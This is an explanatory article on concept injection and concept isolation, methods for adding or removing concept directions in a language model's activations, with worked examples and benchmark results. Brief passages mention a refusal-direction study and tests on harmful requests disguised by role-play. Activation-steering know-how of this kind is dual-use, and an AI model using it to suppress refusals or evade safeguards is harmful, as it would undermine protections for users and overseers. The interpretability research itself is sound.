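# Concept injection and concept isolation: testing what a language model represents by adding and removing concepts inside it

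## What the two methods do and what they act on

Concept injection and concept isolation are two methods for studying what a language model represents as it processes text. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, where many concepts appear as recognisable patterns. In concept injection, researchers add a concept's pattern to these numbers while the model runs. In concept isolation, they separate the pattern from the rest of the numbers and remove it. In both cases, they observe what changes.

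Suppose a researcher has found the pattern for "bread" in a model's internal numbers. While the model answers a question about the rules of tennis, the researcher adds that pattern. If the answer drifts towards loaves and ovens, the added pattern caused the change, because the answer stayed on tennis in an otherwise identical run without it. The researcher then gives the same model a passage about kneading dough and removes the bread pattern from its internal numbers without changing the text. If the model can no longer predict that the thing in the oven is a loaf, its prediction depended on the pattern. If it predicts the loaf as easily as before, either it never needed the pattern or the same information was also stored elsewhere.

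### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network that works on each token's numbers separately. The layer adds its results to the list rather than overwriting it. This running list is called the residual stream, and its state for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token.

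Each activation is a long list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 1,600 numbers. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, it has 5,376, and the model has 62 layers, so one token passing through it produces about 333,000 numbers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran many of its injection experiments on Gemma 3 27B, which is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it.

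Injection is possible because the residual stream is a running sum. A researcher can add a term to it just as a layer does, and nothing in the sum shows which terms came from outside. The running sum also explains why it matters where the researcher injects the vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that if a researcher adds a bread vector in one of the last layers, just before the model converts its numbers into words, it is hardly surprising that the model outputs "bread". A vector injected in an earlier layer passes through more layers, so its effects can reveal more about how the model uses the concept.

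### Concepts as directions

A single one of those 5,376 numbers seldom corresponds to anything a person would name, but patterns across all of them more often do. A direction is a fixed pattern of this kind, and an activation can contain more or less of it, just as a place on a map can be more or less far to the north-east. Both methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions. In the simple version in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), each concept has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts it encodes. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) adds a coefficient for each direction, which is positive when the concept is present and negative when its opposite is present, if the concept has one.

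As a two-dimensional example, suppose the bread direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the activation for some token is (2, 1).

- To measure how much bread the activation contains, multiply the matching numbers and add up: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
- To inject bread, multiply the direction by a chosen number, the injection strength, and add the result. At strength 4 the activation becomes (2 + 2.4, 1 + 3.2) = (4.4, 4.2), and the same measurement now gives 6.
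- To remove bread, subtract exactly the amount that the measurement found: (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which measures 0.

Removal changed both numbers but left neither at zero, because the representation of bread was spread across both. In symbols, let h be the activation, v a direction of length 1, and α the injection strength. Injection replaces h with h + αv, and removal replaces h with h − (h·v)v. A concept vector is a direction that researchers have found for one concept, together with a length.

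How far the linear representation hypothesis holds depends on the concept and on the part of the model being studied. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The best-known counterexample to the strong form is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to count forward through the days. The circle itself is still being examined. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) used tens of thousands of text excerpts ending in a weekday to test whether activations between two days lie along the circle or have only been shifted by the surrounding text.

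Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form has the opposite problem, because a defender can answer any failure by saying that the concept was not one of the "some". They propose that every claim specify a model, a place inside it, a concept and a body of text. They cite a case that shows why the choice of concept matters. In a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, a simple readout of black against white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but a readout of "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The model represented the board as directions, but not in the terms a human observer would try first. Frequency in the training text seems to matter too. In two other models, researchers found the relation between a country and its capital in linear form, but not the rarer relation between a company and its chief executive.

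*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong claim as almost certainly false for this type of model, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. That is enough to justify using them, but a bread vector is still an approximation that researchers have to check, and they have to repeat the check for each new concept or model.

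Directions can also overlap. *PaCE* (2024) gives the example of an activation that means "red apple". If the directions for "red" and "apple" are not at right angles, subtracting everything along "red" also removes some of "apple". *PaCE* proposes calculating the two directions' shares of the activation together, then subtracting only the share for "red". This requires a large set of known directions, and when those directions depend on one another, the activation can be divided in more than one way. Such overlap is common among related concepts. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 pairs of European languages in three models and found that their directions were largely separable, with the remaining overlap tracking how closely the languages are related.

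### Where the terms come from

The term "concept injection" comes from Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. The paper defines it as an application of activation steering, the wider practice of adding vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour for any purpose. Lindsey used it to test whether a model can report what researchers have put into its activations. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) credits Lindsey with devising the test and calls it "a kind of targeted digital neurosurgery". Other groups have adopted the term. For example, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injects concepts into models that process images as well as text.

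"Concept isolation" has no such founding paper, and researchers use "isolate" for several different operations. Lindsey writes that subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another "isolates a vector", so isolating here means finding a direction. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the verb in the same way, for subtracting what all words have in common so that only one word's meaning remains. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), which works on image models, uses it to mean separating concepts that tend to occur together, so that each can be inserted or removed on its own. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) isolates the colour red during training by pushing everything else out of one dimension of a small network, so that deleting that dimension removes little besides red.

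As the counterpart to injection, isolation means separating the part of an activation that carries one concept from the rest, then removing that part to see what depended on it. The usual term for this removal in papers is ablation, or concept erasure when the aim is to make the concept unreadable by any simple method.

Researchers used both methods before they were called concept injection and concept isolation. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They found a direction for "striped" by training a simple classifier to tell photographs of striped things from random ones, then measured how strongly that direction affected the model's "zebra" prediction. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a language model's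 activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Hate" from "Love". They added the difference back in while the model wrote, scaled by what they already called an injection coefficient. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the field a name in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading representations and controlling them.

### Readable, sufficient, necessary

Reading a concept from a model's activations gives weaker evidence than adding or removing the concept. Researchers usually read concepts with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect whether a concept is present from activations alone. A high score can show that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no causal connection to the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept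 Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label, even if the activations don't represent the concept.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read and what affects the model's answer, using a probe for whether a statement is true. They broke the activations of Gemma 2 9B into thousands of smaller components and ranked these in two ways, by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's own answer of "True" or "False". The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top entries. Removing components high in both rankings flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing components high only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and removing random ones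 flipped 1%. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work showing the reverse, in which researchers could steer a model on a property that they could not read from its activations.

Finding out whether a model uses a direction requires intervening on it. Injection tests whether adding the direction is sufficient to produce an effect, and removal tests whether the direction is necessary for it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran both tests on a behaviour in which a model's replies derail. Adding the direction produced derailed replies. Projecting it out at all 80 layers cut them from 21 in 50 to 9 in one split of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed replies, respectively. Most of the behaviour evidently depended on the direction, though some of it survived the removal.

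*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, limits the verdicts "sufficient" and "necessary" to the conditions of the experiment. An injected direction may produce the behaviour while bypassing whatever normally produces it, and a component that is necessary on one set of texts may have a substitute on another. Whether a direction is sufficient also depends on the effect in question. When Marinov and colleagues added their language directions, the scores for individual words shifted systematically, but the researchers gained only limited control over the text the models went on to write.

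Tests of necessity have a further problem, which *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains with an activation of only two numbers. Suppose the model stores the same fact in both, and the probe uses the first. Setting the first number to zero disables the probe, but a new probe can read the fact from the second without loss. If the model's later layers also relied on the first number, its performance collapses even though the information is still there; if they relied on the second, its performance doesn't change. In small models trained to track brackets or to tell odd from even counts, Jiang found that new probes recovered their full accuracy after such a removal. Removing one direction therefore tests whether the model depends on that direction, which is a narrower question than whether it needs the concept.

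The two tests also act on slightly different objects. In the worked example, doubling the length of the bread vector would double the effect of an injection at a given strength but would not change the result of removal, which uses only the line along which the vector points. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* about a well-known study of how models refuse requests. That study added a vector at its full length in one experiment, projected out its direction in another, and reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao, Li and Liu accept both operations as valid but object that the conclusion treats two mathematical objects as one, so a success with one does not automatically support a claim about the other.

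Both methods need backend access, which is the ability to read and change a model's activations as it runs. The model's developer has this access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. API access means sending text to a model through a programming interface, which may return word probabilities with the reply but does not return activations. Chat access means exchanging text with a model through its web page or app.

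## Finding the direction that stands for a concept

A model doesn't come with a list of its concepts, so researchers have to work out the bread direction from its activations. Most methods compare activations from texts that involve bread with activations from texts that don't. The choice of comparison texts and the method of comparison affect what the vector captures besides bread.

### Subtracting activations

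The simplest comparison uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt containing text in capital letters and on a control prompt, then subtracted the second set from the first. This cancelled whatever the prompts had in common and left a vector for "all caps". The method needs only two runs of the model and works for concepts that have no single-word name. The negative of the vector is also meaningful, because it is the vector that swapping the two prompts would produce.

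Two prompts nearly always differ in more than the intended way, and subtracting their activations keeps every difference. Researchers can reduce this problem with a method called difference-in-means, in which they take the mean activation over many texts that express the concept and subtract the mean over many that don't. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, used 72 texts of each kind per concept. Accidental differences tend to cancel as the number of texts grows, but differences that consistently accompany the concept remain. For example, if all the texts about bread are recipes and none of the others are, the vector will contain "recipe" too.

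Lindsey found contrasting pairs hard to standardise, because different models may represent different concepts at different tokens in response to the same prompt. For larger experiments he used one template, "Tell me about {word}", and recorded the activation just before the model's reply. He averaged these activations over 100 baseline words, such as "desks", "gondolas" and "laughter". He then subtracted that average from the activation for each of 50 other words, such as "bread", to get a vector for each word. The procedure is identical for every word and model, but it only covers concepts that fit in the template. The negative of such a vector also has no obvious meaning, because the average of 100 nouns is not the opposite of bread.

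Suppose that activations had only three numbers, and that the template gave these results:

- The activation for "bread" is (4, 1, 2).
- The mean activation over the other words is (1, 1, −2).
- Subtracting the mean gives the concept vector v = (4 − 1, 1 − 1, 2 − (−2)) = (3, 0, 4).
- The length of v is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0, 0.8).

The second number cancels because it is 1 in both cases. It might represent something that all the prompts share, such as being a request for information. Along the unit vector, the bread activation measures 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, and the mean over other words measures 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The difference is 5, the length of v. An average word therefore measures −1 on the bread direction, so zero is not automatically the neutral value.

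### Training a classifier

A concept's direction can also come from a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the weights until the probe separates the two sets of texts as well as it can, and the final weights are the concept vector. Unlike difference-in-means, a probe can give little weight to a number that varies a lot for unrelated reasons. But its weights may not match the pattern the model itself uses.

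To find a concept vector with a recursive feature machine, researchers first train a classifier, which need not be linear, to predict from an activation how strongly the concept is present. For each example, they then calculate which small change to the activation would alter the prediction most. The concept vector is the direction that best summarises those changes across all the examples (the top eigenvector of their average outer product).

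Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied this method to 512 concepts in a *Science* paper of February 2026. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists five classes of concept: fears (such as of marriage or buttons), areas of expertise, moods, fondness for particular places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. To find "conspiracy theorist", the researchers would train the classifier on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a concept and steering with it took under a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples. The team worked on open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and could not test the method on closed commercial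 models such as Claude.

All of these methods require the researcher to name the concept and then supply texts that express it. They therefore need few resources, but they cannot find a concept nobody thought to look for.

### Features of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can find directions without choosing a concept first by training a sparse autoencoder, a small, separate network, on a large collection of a model's activations. The first half of the network converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The second half approximates the original activation using the non-zero numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises non-zero numbers, so the network learns a set of reusable parts, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can add to the model's activations like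 any other concept vector.

An autoencoder can have too many features to label by hand. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one with 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B. Usually another language model reads the texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description. The model writes this label after the direction has been found, so the label may not fit. Wu and colleagues found that the automatic labels they used tended to describe particular words and missed more abstract concepts. Zhao and colleagues add that training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than meaningful parts, and that a single concept may be spread over several features. The method also works only on models for which someone has already trained an autoencoder.

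Autoencoders can still improve vectors that come from other methods. Zhao and colleagues picked out the autoencoder features that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. They amplified those features, rebuilt the activations, and then computed a probe or difference-in-means vector. They tested this filtering on six difficult concepts, including sycophancy and political speech, with 50 prompts each. In all twelve comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, the filtered vector steered more replies in the intended direction than the unfiltered one, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The best filtered vector still shifted only 44% of replies.

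### Directions defined by words

Another way to avoid doubtful labels is to define a direction by its effect on the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activation at one token would change the final-layer activations at that token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts and applied the model's usual conversion from final activations to words. This gives one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. The vector for "bread" represents a readiness to output "bread", now or later, across many contexts.

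The Jacobian lens refines an older technique, the logit lens, which applies the final conversion directly to a middle layer, as if that layer represented things the same way as the last one. The logit lens works well near the end of the model but gives poor readings in earlier layers, where the Jacobian lens still gives sensible words. If J is the averaged matrix of effects and W is the final conversion, the Jacobian lens uses the rows of WJ as its word vectors, and the logit lens leaves out J.

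These vectors need no labelled texts, and their names come from a measured effect. However, each vector belongs to a single token, so the basic method cannot represent a concept whose name takes several tokens. In roughly the first third of the model, the readings are mostly noise. The vectors also leave out the great deal that the model represents but is not disposed to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* took concept vectors from the "Tell me about" template in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approximated each one with a combination of 16 word vectors. The combination typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance, although it produced most of the vector's effect on which word the model reported. Two vectors labelled "bread" can thus differ greatly if they come from different methods.

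### Choosing the token and the layer

A prompt of twenty tokens in a model with 60 layers produces 1,200 activations, and researchers have to decide which to use. Lindsey used activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The attention steps at that token can draw on the whole prompt. But the model is also about to write about bread, so the vector may combine the concept with whatever prepares the model to write about it.

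The token from which researchers take activations can determine whether a concept seems to have a usable direction. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the same 512 concepts. They evoked each one with an opening instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and compared prompts with and without the instruction. In Llama 3.1 8B, every prompt ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the next speaker's label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The researchers kept the texts and the extraction method fixed and changed only which of these four tokens they took activations from.

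Steering the model towards a fear worked for 74.5% of the fears with the opening marker and 10.3% with the closing marker, which the earlier study had used. For moods, the closing marker worked better, succeeding for 99% of them compared with 72.5% for the opening marker. A researcher who had tried only the closing marker could easily have concluded that the model had no direction for most fears.

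Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose, at each layer, the token that attended most strongly to the opening instruction. This raised the average success rate from 49.3% to 78.2%. Telling the model to play someone who is afraid of snakes greatly changes its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly changes its answer to "What color is the sky?", yet a yes-or-no label marks the concept as equally present in both prompts. They then replaced this label with a graded one, based on how strongly the token attended to the instruction, which raised the success rate above 90%. The complete method reached about 95%.

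The best layer also differs between models, and can differ between concepts in the same model, so a layer that suits one model is only a starting guess for the next. Lindsey got the best results about two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1. He extracted and injected each vector at the same layer, so the result doesn't show whether that layer represents concepts most clearly or whether the layers after it respond best to an injection. Davarmanesh and colleagues measured how often the chosen token attended unusually strongly to the instruction at each layer. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the middle layers scored highest and the first and last few scored near zero. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the signal was in earlier layers, with a second band near the end for personas and places. In the larger Qwen models, most of the signal was in later layers.

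### Separating bread from food

Even with a good token and layer, a bread vector will contain more than bread. Only about seven of Lindsey's 100 baseline words are foods, among them "pasta", "rice" and "bacon". The average of all 100 therefore contains little of the food concept, and subtracting it leaves almost all of that concept in the bread vector. Lindsey's list of his study's limits includes the general problem that the vectors may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one.

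In the worked example, suppose researchers have also found a direction for "food", (0, 0, 1). The usual measure of overlap between two directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For two vectors of length 1, the cosine is calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. For bread and food it is 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the two directions overlap a great deal.

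This makes the bread direction a poor detector of bread specifically. Suppose the activation for "rice" is (1, 1, 2), which is the average word plus only a food component. Rice then measures 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 along the bread direction, below the 4 for bread but far above the −1 for an average word. Injecting the vector has the same problem, since a model that starts to write about lunch may be responding to the vector's food component.

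The obvious remedy is to subtract the overlap:

- The part of the bread direction that lies along food is 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 0.8).
- Subtracting it leaves (0.6, 0, 0.8) − (0, 0, 0.8) = (0.6, 0, 0).
- Rescaling to length 1 gives (1, 0, 0).

The new direction is at right angles to the food direction. Rice now measures 1, the same as an average word, while bread still measures 4. The new direction is therefore better at telling bread from other foods.

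Subtracting the food direction also removes most of the original bread vector. The food part accounted for 0.8² = 64% of the squared length, and the cosine between the new direction and the old one is 0.6. Rescaling restores the length but not the food part. Since being a food is part of what bread is, the remaining direction represents only what distinguishes bread from other foods, perhaps loaves, crusts and baking, and the model may never have used that remainder on its own. If injecting (1, 0, 0) has no effect, the original bread direction may have been wrong, or the subtraction may have removed the part that would have had an effect.

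The result also depends on which concept keeps the shared part. Subtracting bread from food instead gives (0, 0, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0, 0.36), or (−0.8, 0, 0.6) after rescaling. This "food" direction has a negative first number, so adding it to an activation pushes the model away from what is distinctive about bread. The right choice depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know whether a model distinguishes bread from rice should take food out of bread, but one who wants to know what the model does with bread as a whole should leave it in. Researchers can also remove the food part while extracting the bread direction, by subtracting the average over other foods instead of the average over assorted nouns.

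### How the methods compare

Before AxBench, most studies tested a few methods on a few concepts, which made their results hard to compare. Wu and colleagues tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that expressed each concept. The detection test also included deliberately difficult negative examples, which were texts without the concept that used a related word in another sense. For the concept of bread, a negative example could use the word as slang for money.

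They measured detection by the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero. These are the averages over the four layers:

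| Method in Wu and colleagues | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as difference-in-means did but steered less than half as well. Using the labelled texts to choose a better autoencoder feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. A direction that identifies a concept in text can evidently be a poor choice for injection.

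The high detection scores may also partly reflect differences between two models' writing, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. A classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using the model's internals, reached 0.914.

Autoencoders might have done better with better labels. The 500 concepts were labels of autoencoder features, so wherever a label was wrong, Wu and colleagues tested the feature on a concept it didn't represent. For the smaller Gemma model, they also had to use autoencoders trained on the version that hadn't been instruction-tuned. Still, when a researcher already knows the concept and can generate a few dozen texts, subtracting two averages takes little compute, and few simple methods work better.

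Prompting was the best way to make a model write about a concept, but it gives a researcher no direction to study. Among the methods that do, ReFT-r1 came closest to prompting. It trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make suitable replies more likely when the vector is added. Steering also depended on the layer. Difference-in-means scored 0.297 for steering at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20, though it detected concepts equally well at both.

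Later work has narrowed the gap between detecting and steering. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested directions from recursive feature machines on 11 tasks and found that they worked well for both, whereas directions learned by fine-tuning were mainly good for steering. Davarmanesh and colleagues reached a success rate of about 95%, which suggests that many earlier failures came from the choice of token and labels. Their figure can't be compared directly with the AxBench scores, because it came from different models and a different judge. It also counts every concept that worked at all, while AxBench lowers a reply's score for ignoring the user's question.

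### Directions that fail in a new context

A direction can pass all its tests on one kind of text and fail on another. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* distinguishes two causes. The direction may represent something that merely accompanied the concept in the training texts, like the recipes in the bread example. Or the model may represent the concept differently in different contexts, in which case no single direction represents it in all of them.

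One experiment produced the first problem on purpose, using as its concept whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In the training texts, 95% of singular subjects came in simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of plural ones came with a relative clause, as in "The grandfathers that the father visits". The researchers then tested the directions on texts with the same pattern, with no pattern and with the pattern reversed. In layer 10 of GPT-2, the difference-in-means direction scored 93%, 50% and 6% respectively. A detector that responded only to relative clauses would have scored 95%, 50% and 5%. The "plural" direction was in effect a direction for relative clauses, which a test using only texts with the training pattern would not have revealed.

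A linear probe did little better, falling from 93% to 19%. No established technique for finding a single direction that holds across contexts scored above 23% on the reversed texts. The paper's own method, CARE, learns a direction that all the contexts share and, for each context, a correction at right angles to that direction. The shared direction alone scored 99%, 91% and 84%.

CARE was less successful with harmful requests that a model should refuse, where the contexts were plain requests and requests disguised by role-play or similar tricks. In Gemma 2B, the shared direction still classified 81% correctly after the pattern reversed, compared with 44% for difference-in-means. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, its accuracy was 44%, which was better than the alternatives but worse than guessing. On a separate set of prompts not used in training, the Gemma direction reached 80%, and the best competing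 method reached 66%.

The corrections matter when the second cause applies. In a partly artificial test, the researchers built activations in which they knew how each context encoded the concept. Exchanging the contexts' corrections made no difference when all contexts used the same direction, but lowered accuracy sharply when two contexts used conflicting directions. Using a single direction in such a case discards information that the model has. On real models, adding the right correction often made interventions more effective, even where the shared direction alone was better for detection.

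In the reversed GPT-2 test, difference-in-means classified only 6% of subjects correctly, but intervening with it still pushed the model towards the opposite verb form more strongly than any other method did. So a vector can change behaviour in the expected way and still be a bad measure of the concept. CARE reduces this risk only for contexts that the researcher has thought of, because each training text must be labelled with its context.

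## Adding a concept and measuring what changes

To inject a concept vector v at strength α, researchers add αv to the activation h at a chosen layer, giving h′ = h + αv. The later layers then compute from h′. The bread vector in the earlier example was v = (3, 0, 4). Suppose the activation for one token in a passage about tennis is h = (2, 5, 1). With α = 2, the next layer receives (2 + 6, 5 + 0, 1 + 8) = (8, 5, 9).

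Researchers must choose which layer to use, which tokens to change, how long to keep injecting and what a strength of 1 means, because the formula doesn't specify these. Their choices differ and can determine whether an injection seems to work.

### Layer, tokens and duration

Many studies inject concepts near the middle of the model. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found that strong injections in middle and late layers favoured words more closely related to the concept than injections in early layers did. But the best layer depends on the task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector to one of nine sentences and asked the open-weight model OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. It answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they injected at layer 0, but 37.7% when they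 injected at layer 6.

Some researchers inject a concept at many layers at once. The vgel.me post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* describes adding "cat" and "bread" vectors in 22 of a model's 64 layers. These additions accumulate because the residual stream is a running sum, so a strength of 20 in that setup isn't comparable to a strength of 20 at a single layer.

Researchers can add the vector to every token of the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues usually did, or only to the last one. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) changed only the tokens of the text under study, not the surrounding instructions. Rubin and colleagues changed only the words of one sentence, because their question was about where the injection had happened.

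Researchers can also keep injecting the vector at each new token as the model writes. This is common in steering but may be unnecessary. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering briefly at the start, often at a single token, kept much of the effect and did less harm to the model's general abilities. There is a stronger reason to stop early when testing whether a model can report an injection, because a bread vector that is still active during the answer can produce the word "bread" directly. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concluded that models' guesses at the injected concept seem to come from this effect.

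### Why too much strength breaks the text

At α = 2, the raw bread vector adds a length of 10, while a vector of length 1 adds 2. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difference by first rescaling every vector to length 1, so that α is the length added. But activations are longer in some layers and models than in others, so an added length that is large relative to the activations in one layer or model can be negligible in another.

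Rubin and colleagues therefore measured the median length of the activations at the chosen layer and used it as their unit. On their scale, a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. Equal strengths may still disturb two models by different amounts, but the numbers are easier to interpret. In the tennis example, the original activation has length √(4 + 25 + 1) ≈ 5.5, and the injection adds a vector of length 10. If 5.5 is the median length, the strength is about 1.8.

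An addition longer than the original activation can drown out the rest of its content, because each layer rescales an activation to a standard size before working on it. If that size is 1, the original activation becomes (0.37, 0.91, 0.18) and the injected one becomes (0.61, 0.38, 0.69). If the second number represents tennis, the injection added nothing to it, but rescaling reduced it from 0.91 to 0.38 because the other two numbers grew. At α = 20 the activation is (62, 5, 81), which rescales to (0.61, 0.05, 0.79). This is almost exactly the bread direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), with hardly any tennis left.

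Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If researchers add the vector at every token and keep raising α, the model's output approaches what it would produce from the concept vector alone, whatever the prompt. At α = 200, the most likely next words for a "math" vector included "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean". A model can't write a sentence if the same few words are the most likely at every step. In some cases the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the text was equally useless.

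At moderate strengths, a word's probability can rise and then fall as the strength increases. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, each unit of strength multiplies a word's weight by a fixed factor, and the model rescales the weights so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that at strength 0 the next word in a sentence about tennis is "court" with probability 98.9%, "oven" with 1% and "bread" with 0.1%. Each unit of strength multiplies the weight of "bread" by 8 and that of "oven" by 3, and leaves that of "court" unchanged. At strength 3, "oven" rises to about 15% and "bread" to 29%. At strength 6, "bread" reaches 97% and "oven" falls back below 3%.

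Most words follow the same course as "oven", rising to a peak and then falling as a few others take over. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed this pattern across eleven language models. They also found that when α is small, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows roughly with α², so doubling a weak injection about quadruples the added error. The concept's presence in the output usually follows an S-shaped curve. The useful range therefore lies between strengths that barely affect the output and strengths that ruin it. They suggest finding the strength at which the text starts to break down, then searching below it for the strength that adds the most of the concept with an acceptable loss of quality. The best strength varies with the prompt, so a value tuned on one set of prompts may be wrong for another.

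### How an injection reaches other tokens

An injection at one token can affect every token after it. At each layer, the model computes two more lists of numbers, a key and a value, from each token's activation. When the model processes a later token, attention compares that token with the earlier keys and takes in a mixture of the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. If a researcher injects the concept of bread at the fifth token, later layers compute that token's keys and values from an activation that contains the concept. Attention can then carry some of it to the sixth token. The first four tokens stay the same because attention in these models draws only on the current token and earlier ones.

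The model stores keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Those computed during an injection stay in the cache, so the injection can have effects after it has ended. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The researchers had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so any remaining influence had to come from the stored keys and values.

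*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the same store. According to the paper, the effect of ordinary steering can compound across layers and from one new token to the next, which makes the result sensitive to the exact settings. Its method instead changes the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt.

Some of this spread happens even in an untrained model. In networks with random weights, Rubin and colleagues injected random directions into one sentence in a list of nine. A probe reading a token just after the list identified the right sentence 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% without an injection. After another 256 tokens, its accuracy was still 21.5%. Detecting an injection at a later token therefore shows that its effect reached that token, but not that the model uses it.

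An injection also affects later text through the words the model writes. If an injection leads the model to start a story about a bakery, those words stay in the conversation and influence what comes next. *One Token Can Be Enough* suggests that either route might explain why the effects of brief steering last, but doesn't determine which one does.

### Choosing what to measure

The most sensitive measure is the probability of words that express the concept. Researchers compare this probability with and without the injection at the same point in the text, and can detect changes too small to affect the words the model writes. In one vgel.me test, a "cat" injection raised the probability that the model would say it detected an injected thought from 0.15% to 0.52%, though its reply would almost always have been "no" in both cases. But this measure needs a list of suitable words, which is harder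 to write for an abstract concept like dishonesty than for a concrete one like bread.

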